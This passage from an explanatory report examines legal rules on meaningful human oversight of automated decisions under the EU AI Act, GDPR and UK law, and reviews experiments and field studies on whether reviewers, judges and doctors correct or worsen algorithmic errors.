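| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Knowing that the score is unreliable for people with irregular pay, and noticing if it suddenly flags twice as many claims |
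| Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on its output | Practising on cases where the score is wrong |
| Interpret the output correctly | Knowing whether "80" means an 80% chance of fraud or a score higher than that of 80% of claimants |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Paying a claim that the system flagged |
| Intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe stop | Halting the system after a faulty update |

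These duties cover much of what Sterz and colleagues ask for. The first and third give the overseer epistemic access, and the last two give causal power. Awareness of automation bias helps a little with self-control, although people can know about a bias and still have it. Article 14 doesn't address whether overseers want to reduce the risk. It also sets no minimum time per case and no share of errors an overseer must catch.

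Article 26 separately requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. According to the commentary *EU AI Act human oversight*, authority is the one most often missing, and an overseer doesn't really have it if a manager reviews every override as an exception. Sterz and colleagues had a similar worry about reviewers who must file a report each time they disagree.

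Article 14 sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from street cameras against a list of suspects. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified it. A second check catches more false matches if it is independent of the first. Suppose each checker wrongly confirms 20% of false matches. If they work independently, both will confirm a false match only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), but if the second follows the first, the figure remains 20%. The second check also causes more true matches to be rejected. If each checker wrongly rejects 10% of true matches, at least one of two independent checkers will reject a true match 19% of the time (1 − 0.9²).

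An explanatory recital to the Act, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows one of the two people checking a match to be the person operating the system. The exception for policing, migration, border control and asylum is a larger gap, because EU or national law can waive the second check in those areas as disproportionate. The officials most likely to stop someone because of a false match may therefore not need a second person to confirm it.

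### Adding a human does not lower the risk class

A company cannot avoid Article 14 by adding a human reviewer, an important difference from the wording of Article 22. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system's classification depends on its intended use, regardless of human involvement. Oversight is a duty that follows from the high-risk classification, so providing it doesn't exempt a system from that classification.

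A company can claim an exemption if the system does only a minor task, such as a narrow procedural step, preparatory work, or polishing work a person has already completed. How people use the system can be evidence of this. But a system that profiles people never qualifies, which would normally rule out a score that predicts whether a particular claimant is a fraudster. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, published for consultation, linked components are assessed as a whole, so a company can't qualify by splitting a system into harmless-looking parts.

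None of this binds officials yet. Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed it in July because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems on the Act's list of uses, which covers most of those officials would use, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

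If a system is already in use when the rules begin to apply, they cover it only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A benefits office that bought a scoring system in 2025 and never altered it could therefore use it for more than three and a half years from now before Article 14 applied.

### The British test

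The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 put the idea of the 2018 guidance into British statute. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. According to *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox, 2026), the new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and are not retroactive.

The same Act made automated decisions easier to justify. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* (2026) quotes the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describing a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". Stricter conditions remain for decisions based on especially sensitive data. So UK law now defines a human decision more firmly than the GDPR does, but requires one in fewer situations.

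The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance of 31 March 2026, explains what meaningful involvement requires. The person should:

- review the decision at a point where this can actually affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks
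- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

Reviewers should meet these criteria in every case. The ICO does not accept spot checks, because a supervisor who checks one decision in twenty leaves the other nineteen without any human involvement. The review must also come before the decision takes effect. In one of the ICO's examples, a bank's software sets credit limits and a person reviews them only if a customer complains, so the ICO counts those decisions as solely automated. By contrast, a human resources manager is meaningfully involved when they review the data from an automatic clocking-in system and then decide to warn an employee about lateness.

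This tests the conditions of the review and the reviewer's conduct, so reviewer D should pass despite rarely disagreeing with the machine. The draft's call for a review that ensures "actual impact on the outcome" is less helpful, because D has no impact on 998 cases out of 1,000. The sensible reading is that D must be able to change the outcome of any case, not that D must change more of them.

The ICO also holds that designing or building a system is not meaningful involvement, because designers work long before the system decides about any real person and cannot alter a specific outcome. The same reasoning would exclude annotators, even if the system learned from their labels whom to reject. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues make a similar distinction.

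However, the ICO accepts that a person can make a decision in advance in one kind of case. If a business chooses which payment cards to accept and a machine then rejects the others, the ICO regards the choice of cards as the decision, and a human made it. The designer of a scoring system also makes choices in advance, but the system evaluates information about a person and produces a judgement that no human has made, whereas the card machine only applies a fixed rule. This distinction will be hard to apply to a long list of fixed rules whose combined effect nobody foresaw.

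The guidance was still a draft in July 2026. The ICO closed its consultation on 29 May and will withdraw its older guidance when the new version is final, according to its *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). The regulator must also write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which Burges Salmon expected later in the year (*Automated decision-making*, 2026).

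### What employers were actually doing

On the day it published the draft, the ICO also reported on how employers use automated tools to recruit staff. The study drew on contact with more than 30 employers, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations* (2026). These tools typically score how well each candidate suits the job. Most of the employers believed they used the scores only to support decisions, because a hiring manager looked at a dashboard and selected candidates by hand. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* concludes that, in practice, employers were using the tools to make solely automated decisions.

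In the ICO's case study, a tool marks each candidate red, amber or green and gives the manager everyone's answers. The manager is trained to review all the scores, but starts with the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red candidates' rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button.

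One manager using one tool can therefore make both kinds of decision in the same afternoon. Only the successful candidates get a human decision, although the unsuccessful ones have more reason to want one. This is because reviewing the unsuccessful candidates properly would use up much of the time that the employer bought the tool to save. If 120 of 200 candidates are red and each set of answers takes five minutes to read, the review takes ten hours.

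The ICO says employers can either review every candidate properly or accept that the decisions are automated and apply the legal safeguards. The report can't show how common inadequate review is, because it doesn't count the employers who fell short and it describes much of its evidence as only suggesting that managers were unlikely to look at low scores. It also cites a survey of 1,000 British recruitment professionals in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely. The employers were not public bodies, but a caseworker who sorts a long queue of claims by colour would face the same temptation and legal test.

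### Discretion in North America

American courts have accepted risk scores because judges keep discretion over how to use them. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. The court acknowledged that COMPAS was imperfect, but it allowed judges to consider the scores in sentencing as long as they exercised discretion about each defendant. Indiana's Supreme Court reasoned similarly in 2010, when it left trial judges to give such tools "appropriate weight".

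The companies and agencies that develop or use the scores make the same argument. According to Green, the developer of COMPAS accepts that the tool makes mistakes and encourages staff to override it where appropriate. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the department that uses the child welfare score expected few unintended harms partly because its workers were willing to use their own discretion.

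This reasoning is sound only if officials can tell when a score is wrong. A judge may have full authority to ignore COMPAS and still lack this ability, as Bainbridge's operators did. A right to disagree provides one of Green's three components. Whether judges use that right well is a factual question that experiments and court records can help answer.

Two other North American rules are more specific. Washington State's 2020 law lets state and local agencies use facial recognition in certain cases, but requires "meaningful human review" of high-impact decisions. Canada's directive on automated decisions, in its 2021 wording, requires that a person intervene at specific points in any federal decision likely to have a high or very high impact, and that a human make the final decision.

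Canada's rule is stricter than Article 22 in one respect, because Article 22 lets a government automate even serious decisions if it passes a law with safeguards. But Canada's rule is looser in that an official who signs without reading appears to meet its requirement that a person make the final decision.

### Can a nominal reviewer get around the rules?

Imagine an official who approves every output of a benefits system within seconds. The effect of that official's presence differs from one rule to the next:

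| Rule | Effect of a reviewer who only approves |
|---|---|
| Article 22, by its wording | Arguably takes the decision outside the rule |
| Article 22, under the 2018 guidance | None: the decision is still solely automated |
| Article 22, after SCHUFA | May not matter, if the score plays a determining role |
| UK test since February 2026 | None: the involvement is not meaningful |
| AI Act | None on whether the system is high-risk |
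| Canada's directive (2021) | Appears to satisfy the demand for a human final decision |
| *Loomis* | Falls short of the discretion that the court expected, but a defendant would struggle to prove it |

On paper, the loophole that Green described has become much narrower in Europe. Proof remains a problem, because a claimant sees only a signed letter and cannot tell how long the official spent on the file. In its draft, the ICO tells organisations to record how a person took part in each decision. Such a record would help if it contained the time spent, the documents opened and the reasons given, but a ticked box that reads "reviewed by a human" would prove no more than the signature does.

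Rules that depend on meaningful human involvement also give an agency a reason to claim that it reviews cases properly, because proper review exempts it from providing the safeguards for automated decisions. The employers in the ICO's study may have believed their own claims. A regulator could remove this incentive by giving people the same rights to an explanation and an appeal regardless of how the agency reached its decision.

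### Is there a right to a human decision?

These rules rest on the idea that people are entitled to have a human decide about them. Green, citing the legal scholar Aziz Huq, accepts that a general right of this kind may be inadvisable. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Huq examined the usual justifications, including accuracy, the chance to take part in the decision and the need for reasons, and found that none supports a general right. Human officials also make mistakes and discriminate, and they can't always explain how they reached a conclusion. Huq instead proposed a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". In the ordinary statistical sense, a risk score is well calibrated if, for example, about 30 of every 100 people it gives a 30% risk of rearrest are rearrested.

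The record of Michigan's unemployment agency supports this argument. Its fraud accusations were often wrong even when a person had reviewed them, and a human official's involvement is little comfort to a claimant who is falsely accused.

The best defence of a right to a human decision is that a score can leave out things that matter to a case. Reuben Binns argued in 2020 that individual justice means judging a case on its own merits, without generalising from earlier cases. A machine learning model can only generalise from earlier cases. It can be perfectly calibrated for parents with a certain record and still ignore a fact about one mother that nobody thought to collect, or whether that fact should excuse her. Deciding what should count is a moral judgement that better calibration cannot replace.

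Binns's argument supports a right to a human decision only where the decision needs moral judgement. Deciding whether to take a child from its parents needs a great deal of it, but checking whether a pensioner has reached the qualifying age needs none, and involving an official would only delay the payment. Huq's objection still applies to decisions that need judgement, because a right to a human decision gives little protection if the official defers to the algorithm's score. The argument therefore works only for a right to have an official consider the case, which is harder to guarantee than having an official sign the decision.

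A right to challenge an automated decision is cheaper than having an official review every case, and British law now relies on it more heavily. Its value depends on how many people use it. If a system wrongly refuses 1,000 claims and one claimant in ten asks for a review, 900 people will go without the money even if the reviewer corrects every mistake in the cases reviewed.

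## Do reviewers catch the machine's mistakes in experiments?

Laws that rely on human review assume that a reviewer who can override a machine will correct more errors than they add. Researchers can test this assumption in experiments where they know the right answers.

Suppose a machine answers yes or no and is wrong in a share *e* of cases. A reviewer overrides a share *h* of its wrong answers, which corrects them, and a share *f* of its right answers, which spoils them. The share of errors left is then

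errors after review = *e*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The first term is the machine's errors that the reviewer misses, and the second is the errors that the reviewer adds. Without a review the share would be *e*, so the review reduces errors only if

*h*/*f* > (1 − *e*)/*e*

If the machine is wrong in 10% of cases, the reviewer must be more than 9 times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one to correct more mistakes than they introduce. The required ratio rises with the machine's accuracy, to more than 99 if the machine is wrong in 1% of cases.

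The invented reviewer C overrode 70% of the wrong answers and about 3.3% of the right ones, a ratio of 21. The table shows how C would do with better and worse machines:

| Machine's errors in 1,000 cases | Ratio the reviewer must exceed | Errors after C's review |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 2.3 | about 113 |
| 100 | 9 | 60 |
| 50 | 19 | about 47 |
| 10 | 99 | 36 |

With the best of these machines, C more than triples the number of errors, despite being as good at reviewing as before. The condition, however, treats all errors as equally bad. If leaving a wrong answer in place does ten times as much harm as making a right one wrong, the ratio that C must exceed falls from 99 to 9.9, and the review is worthwhile again.

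Suppose a reviewer works out every case without seeing the machine's answer, is right with probability *a* whether or not the machine is, and overrides whenever the two answers differ. Then *h* = *a* and *f* = 1 − *a*, and the condition in the formula becomes *a* > 1 − *e*, which means this reviewer helps only if they are more accurate than the machine. A less accurate reviewer can still help, but only by recognising when to defer to the machine.

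### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias lowers *h*, because the reviewer lets wrong answers stand. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) divides the effects of this bias into what psychologists call errors of commission and errors of omission. A caseworker commits an error of commission if she stops a claimant's payments because of a high fraud score, even though the file shows the score is wrong. She commits an error of omission if she overlooks an obvious fraud because the system did not flag it. If an office sends its caseworkers only the flagged files, they cannot catch the frauds the system missed.

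According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey of research on aviation, medicine and the military attributed over-reliance to how people divide their attention. Someone with a hundred files has good reason to spend less time on those a usually reliable system has already assessed. Research summarised in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* found that complex tasks and time pressure may increase over-reliance, while having to justify a decision to others reduces it.

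The opposite fault is rejecting good advice, which raises *f*. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes early experiments on *algorithm aversion*, in which people discounted an algorithm's forecasts after seeing it make a mistake, even though it still did better than the human alternative. In other experiments, lay people gave an algorithm's advice more weight than the same advice from a person.

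The same reviewer can accept wrong answers and override right ones. The invented reviewer B, for example, overrode as many answers as the machine got wrong, but most of the answers B overrode were correct.

### Predicting rearrest and loan defaults

In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) tested how well people use risk scores. They recruited 1,156 Mechanical Turk workers to assess criminal defendants and 732 to assess borrowers. Each worker read short profiles of 40 real people and estimated the chance that a defendant would be rearrested or miss their trial, or that a borrower would default. The researchers knew the outcome of every case. Some workers saw only the profile, while others also saw a risk score from an algorithm the researchers had built to resemble those in use.

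Each estimate scored 1 − (estimate − outcome)², where the outcome was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect estimate scored 1, and an estimate of 50% always scored 0.75.

| What the worker saw | Defendants | Borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| Profile only | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Profile and risk score | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Profile first, then the risk score after making an estimate | 0.782 | 0.813 |
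| Profile and risk score, with the real outcome after each case | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| Algorithm alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

The risk score generally made people more accurate, but in every version they did worse than the algorithm. Explaining the score or filling it in as the default answer made no significant difference compared with simply showing it.

Telling people the outcome made them less accurate. After the first case, many began to give more extreme answers such as 0%, probably because the outcome they saw was always all or nothing. If a defendant's true risk is 30%, an estimate of 0% scores 0.70 on average, while an estimate of 30% scores 0.79.

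The outcomes were hard to predict. About 32% of the defendants in the sample broke the terms of their release, so a worker who ignored the profiles and answered "30%" every time would have scored about 0.78, slightly better than the workers who saw both the profile and the risk score. Much of the benefit of the risk score may have come from giving people a better idea of how common rearrest is, and little from their judgement of individual defendants.

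Green and Chen also found that workers could not tell how accurate they or the algorithm were. They tested five ways of presenting the score, each with cases about defendants and cases about borrowers. In just one of these ten combinations, workers relied more on the score in cases where it was more accurate, and in three they relied on it less in such cases.

This part of the evidence is weaker than it looks. If the algorithm gave a defendant a 20% risk and the police then rearrested him, that counted as a poor prediction, although 20% may have been the best estimate anyone could make. The workers also saw only the facts that the algorithm used, plus the defendants' race and gender, so they had very little extra information to help them spot mistakes. The experiment is therefore good evidence that lay people don't improve a score by reweighing the same facts, but weaker evidence about a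 judge who has read the case file and heard the defendant.

The algorithm did not use race, but people gave its score different weight depending on the defendant's race, which a test of the algorithm alone would have missed. Green and Chen measured the score's influence on a scale where 0 means that people ignored it and 1 means that they adopted it completely. When people simply saw the score next to the profile and it was higher than people's unaided estimates, its influence was 0.50 for Black defendants and 0.12 for white defendants. *Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2020) summarises an earlier experiment in which scores that suggested a higher risk had 25.9% more influence on predictions about Black defendants.

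Green and Chen warn of an "empty cycle of oversight", in which an institution adopts an algorithm to improve on people's judgement and then asks the same people to correct the algorithm. Bainbridge made much the same objection about operators of industrial plants.

### Following advice that one already agrees with

People may accept advice mainly when it fits what they expect. In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave Dutch police officers recommendations from a mock predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their own intuition, and explanations did not change how much they trusted the system.

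The researchers considered this partly good news, since officers who do not follow a system blindly may correct its mistakes. But in a yes-or-no decision, an officer who follows only the advice they agree with always keeps their first answer, so they reduce errors only if they are more accurate than the machine.

In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Alon-Barkat and Busuioc looked for a more harmful version of this, in which people follow advice when it matches a stereotype about a group. They call it *selective adherence*. In three experiments in the Netherlands, they showed participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence.

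In the first experiment, with 605 participants, people were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than one from a human expert. The second, with 904 participants, also varied the teacher's ethnic background. People were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert.

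The 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment did not show selective adherence. The experiment took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the scandal from other differences between civil servants and the earlier participants. Selective adherence is therefore a demonstrated risk, but the best evidence for it comes from people who are not officials.

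### Professionals and a discriminatory system

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would resist a system that discriminated. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), 528 people in Italy and Germany did timed sums and decided how much of the profit from a loan to return to the lender. The researchers used the results to train models that predicted how well a job or loan applicant would do. The "fair" models ignored gender and nationality, while the "generic" models used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

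The researchers then asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals to choose between applicants in 12 pairs. 460 of the professionals decided alone, 474 had advice from a fair model and 477 had advice from a generic one. The researchers told those with a generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of the applicants they chose had performed.

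The professionals were equally likely to follow the fair and the generic models, and they didn't follow either very often. Even when a model gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the models' advice.

This small influence still changed who was successful. Professionals who decided alone favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair models and turned into discrimination against women with the generic models. The generic models also led to discrimination against Italians.

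A biased system pushes every decision in the same direction, while people disagree with it for varied reasons whose effects partly cancel out. So even advice that people often reject can make their decisions more discriminatory overall.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, and partly overrode the models to suit their own discriminatory preferences. The low rate of agreement supports the first claim. The second needs a qualification, because personal preferences affected choices just as much when people decided without the models' advice.

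The pay also gave people a reason to follow the discriminatory models, which were right in about 91% of the researchers' checks, compared with about 85% for the fair ones. Nobody earned anything for treating applicants fairly. That incentive may be realistic, since the 13 participants interviewed afterwards described their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge company guidelines. Sterz and colleagues would say that such reviewers lack fitting intentions, which more information about the model's bias would not necessarily change.

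### Bad advice from a chatbot

Language models explain their advice in fluent prose, and *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* argues that these explanations make the advice seem more credible. Unlike a wrong risk score, which is only a number, a chatbot's wrong diagnosis may come with a paragraph that sounds like a colleague's opinion.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial, doctors diagnosed six written cases with optional help from ChatGPT. The trial's registry entry, *Automation Bias in Physician LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, lists an enrolment of 44 doctors registered in Pakistan, who all had to have completed training in using chatbots. Another entry, *Trust or Verify?*, lists the model as GPT-4o, which is now well behind the best models.

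One group saw only correct advice. For the other group, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three of the six cases. The doctors could accept, change or reject any suggestion. According to AI-Rx, a healthcare newsletter, average accuracy was 84.9% with correct advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice. The newsletter reports a drop of 14 percentage points, which is presumably an adjusted estimate, since the simple difference is 11.6 points.

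Those averages cover all six cases. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, accuracy on those cases must have been about 62%, or 23 points below the other group. Training and the freedom to ignore the chatbot therefore did not fully protect the doctors from its errors. However, the trial compared flawed advice only with correct advice, so it cannot show whether these doctors would have done better without the chatbot.

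Public officials face a similar problem. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a paper on American food assistance, mentions a randomised trial in which caseworkers used a chatbot to help them answer factual questions. The chatbot could support them when it was accurate. If caseworkers reliably caught its mistakes, an inaccurate chatbot would do little more than waste their time, so its accuracy would matter much less.

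### Are two better than the better one?

The results of individual experiments on people and AI conflict, so *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together. In more than 95% of the human-AI combinations, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

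To compare performance across tasks, the researchers divided each difference in performance by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual results vary. They call this number *g*. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points.

On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). Which comparison matters depends on the available choices. If the law requires a judge to decide, the judge's results with the AI should be compared with the judge's results without it. A company that could use either the AI or a person alone should want the combination to do better than both.

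The second comparison is demanding. It assumes the company already knows which of the two is better. When their results are close, picking the higher one also partly rewards luck, which makes the combination look slightly worse than it is.

The most useful finding concerns who was better to begin with:

| Better alone | Combination compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|
| Person | *g* = 0.46, a gain |
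| AI | *g* = −0.54, a loss |

Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. In detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. In classifying photographs of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with its advice.

With the hotel reviews, the AI was wrong in 27% of cases, so people could improve on its accuracy only if they were more than 2.7 times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one (0.73/0.27). But accuracy was 4 points lower than with the AI alone, so they didn't manage this. With the birds, people using the AI did better than either did alone, so they must have been fairly good at choosing between their own answer and the AI's. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who know a task better are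 also better at judging when to trust the advice.

Green argues that the vast majority of research suggests people cannot reliably perform the oversight functions that policies expect of them. The meta-analysis supports a narrower conclusion, that people on average improved on the AI's results when they were better than it at the task and made them worse when they were not. This is still a problem for many policies, since agencies often buy a system because they expect it to be more accurate than their staff.

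The type of task mattered too. When people had to choose from a fixed set of options, human-AI combinations did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (*g* = −0.27). Combinations seemed to do better when people had to create something, such as a text or an image (*g* = 0.19), but this estimate rests on only 34 results and the gain could be due to chance. Most official decisions, such as whether to grant a benefit, are choices from a fixed set of options.

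### What newer models change

Most of the systems in that meta-analysis were not generative AI. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, published an update limited to generative AI, which covers 420 papers and hardly overlaps with the first. The pattern was the same:

| Combination compared with | 2024 meta-analysis | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
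| The better of people or AI alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. They overlap, so it isn't clear that combinations have become worse relative to the better of the two, but there is no sign that they have improved. The second comparison in the update uses only 171 of its 1,955 results, because few of the experiments tested the AI alone.

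AI agents searched for the papers, selected them and extracted the data for the update, and the researchers checked a sample of only 30 papers at each step. The update also includes only peer-reviewed papers, and because peer review takes time, many of the experiments probably used models much weaker than today's.

Better models reduce the number of errors that reach a reviewer, but they also make it harder for the reviewer to help. Suppose a new model cuts the error rate from 10% to 2%. Reviewer C, who catches 70% of errors, would then have to spoil fewer than 1.4% of the right answers to be useful, compared with 7.8% before. C spoils 3.3%. In the update's experiments on decisions, the AI alone already did significantly better than people alone, which is when the earlier meta-analysis found losses.

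Reliable models may also make people less watchful. Spatola (2026) reports in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that people relied more over time on systems that gave them direct answers, and that this reliance made them less able to notice even obvious errors in the system's later advice. If this holds generally, a short test of a new system will overestimate how well its reviewers will perform after a year.

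In the 2026 update, human-AI combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Only three experiments in the earlier meta-analysis had tried this with a division of labour fixed in advance. The update's result is a correlation, and the experiments that divided tasks may have differed in other ways, but it suggests that checking every output may not be the best use of people's time.

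### How realistic are the experiments?

The machines in these experiments make far more mistakes than an agency would accept. In the trial with doctors, half of the cases in one group contained a deliberate error. At that rate, a reviewer helps if they are even slightly more likely to override a wrong answer than a right one. Such high rates are practical for researchers, who would need about 5,000 reviewed cases to see how people respond to 50 wrong answers from a machine that is wrong 1% of the time.

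Reviewers probably catch a smaller share of the machine's mistakes at work than in these experiments, because mistakes are rarer at work. Someone who has just seen two mistakes is likely to look for a third, while someone who sees one in a hundred cases gets little practice and has little reason to expect another. But frequent mistakes can also make people distrust good advice, so reviewers might change fewer right answers to wrong ones at work than they do in an experiment.

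Many of the participants are lay people, which can make a large difference to the results. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) tested members of the general public and cadets at the United States Military Academy on an identification task with AI advice. When the advice was wrong on an easy item, an estimated 18.2% of the public followed it, compared with 8.3% of the cadets. The cadets had no official duties in the experiment either, but they are closer than the public to the people who might use such a system.

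Even the cadets' result would not be enough with a very accurate machine. If a system is wrong 1% of the time, a reviewer who rejects about 92% of its wrong answers would still have to accept more than 99% of its right ones to reduce errors, and do so on difficult cases as well as easy ones.

The stakes are low as well. Green and Chen paid up to five cents for each estimate, and their participants' hourly earnings suggest that the session took about a quarter of an hour. A judge has more time and a stronger reason to look closely, and may also worry about being blamed for releasing someone with a high score who then commits a crime. Higher stakes could therefore make judges more careful, or lead them to detain more people.

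Experiments need a right answer to compare decisions with. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that there often isn't one when oversight concerns fairness. A hiring manager and the company that built the software may disagree about what makes a shortlist fair, and the accepted view may change over time.

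## What do officials do with algorithmic advice at work?

Researchers can easily count how often officials override an algorithm, but it is harder to tell whether the overrides were good decisions. Court files seldom contain the right answer, which researchers know for every case in an experiment. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody can find out whether that person would have committed a crime after release. Researchers have therefore looked for situations in which chance decided who handled a case or what the official saw on the screen.

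### Kentucky's bail recommendation

After an arrest in the United States, a judge usually decides whether the defendant can go home until the trial and whether they must first deposit money as bail. Kentucky has scored defendants' risk since 1976. From March 2011, its scale ran from 0 to 24. A new charge while another case was pending, for example, added seven points. Judges saw only whether the total counted as low, moderate or high risk (McKay, 2025, *Who decides?*). In June 2011, a new law recommended that judges set no money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk, who made up about 90% of cases.

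In a 2018 study, the law professor Megan Stevenson found that releases without money bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the change, according to The Intercept (2020). Judges then gradually returned to their old habits, and by early 2016 more than half of the increase had disappeared. The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* reports that the median judge released only 37% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, and so departed from the recommendation about two thirds of the time. Judges did so even though, according to *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?*, they had to give a reason for each override.

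Stevenson's comparison of releases before and after the law shows that something changed in June 2011, but not which part of the law caused the change. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, tried to isolate the effect of the recommendation. Kentucky calculated risk the same way before and after June 2011, so the recommendation gave judges no new information about any defendant. If judges used algorithms only for information, the recommendation should have had no effect.

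Albright compared low- and moderate-risk defendants with high-risk ones, for whom the law made no recommendation, and looked closely at those just either side of the cut-off, with scores of 13 and 14. Lenient decisions rose by about 50% for the low- and moderate-risk group. Part of this rise may have come from the law's separate requirement that judges consider the risk levels, which some had previously ignored. Albright estimates that judges had already used the levels in about 80% of cases, and attributes a rise of 30–40% in borderline cases to the recommendation alone. Albright also looked at people who faced only misdemeanour charges and had no risk factors. Their low risk was obvious without a score, yet lenient decisions for them still rose by about 15 percentage points.

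Albright's explanation is that judges worry about blame. Releasing someone who then commits a crime is a visible mistake, while jailing someone needlessly leaves no evidence of the error. If the legislature has recommended release, it shares the blame for a release that goes wrong. The results fit this explanation but don't measure what judges were thinking, and some may just have wanted to do what the legislature asked.

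An earlier version of the paper, Albright (2024), found that the recommendation helped Black defendants less than white defendants with identical scores, mainly because judges who saw more Black defendants were less likely to respond to it. The statewide rule therefore widened the racial gap even though it gave the same advice for the same score. Much of the difference was between judges, rather than in how individual judges treated Black and white defendants.

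### Which judges improve on the algorithm?

None of this shows whether the overrides were mistakes. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) investigated that in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, using 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

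Comparing judges' raw results would be unfair, because a judge who releases more people will usually see more of them miss court or get arrested again. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 14 of them miss court or are arrested again. If releasing the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores would have led to only 12 such cases, the judge chose less well than the algorithm, however strict or lenient the judge prefers to be.

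The algorithm's 80 would include some people whom this judge kept in jail, so the researchers had to estimate how those people would have behaved if released. They used the court's rota, which assigned judges to cases more or less at random within each shift, so different judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly all defendants below a given score. The researchers plotted each judge's misconduct rate against the share of defendants the judge released, and extended the line to the point where a judge would release everyone.

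On average, judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, compared with the algorithm at the same release rate. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% chose no better than chance, like the invented reviewer B. The other 10% did better than the algorithm and also made fairer decisions.

The better and weaker judges had similar experience and overrode the algorithm about equally often for defendants who looked similar on paper. They differed in how they used information the algorithm did not have. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether a defendant could afford bail, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to hearing a case in which someone had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. They then detained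 more low-risk defendants, with no detectable improvement in misconduct rates.

These judges had little chance to learn about the defendants. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing. Hearings took place by video and lasted less than five minutes, and prosecutors almost never attended. The study is strong evidence about judges in those conditions, but weaker evidence about judges who question the defendant.

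The method also assumes that judges have one aim, to prevent missed court dates and new arrests. The law in that city limits them to this aim, and the results were similar when the researchers counted only violent crime or only missed court dates. The estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to show reliably who belongs to the best 10%, so a court could not use them to choose six judges and let only those override the algorithm.

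### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

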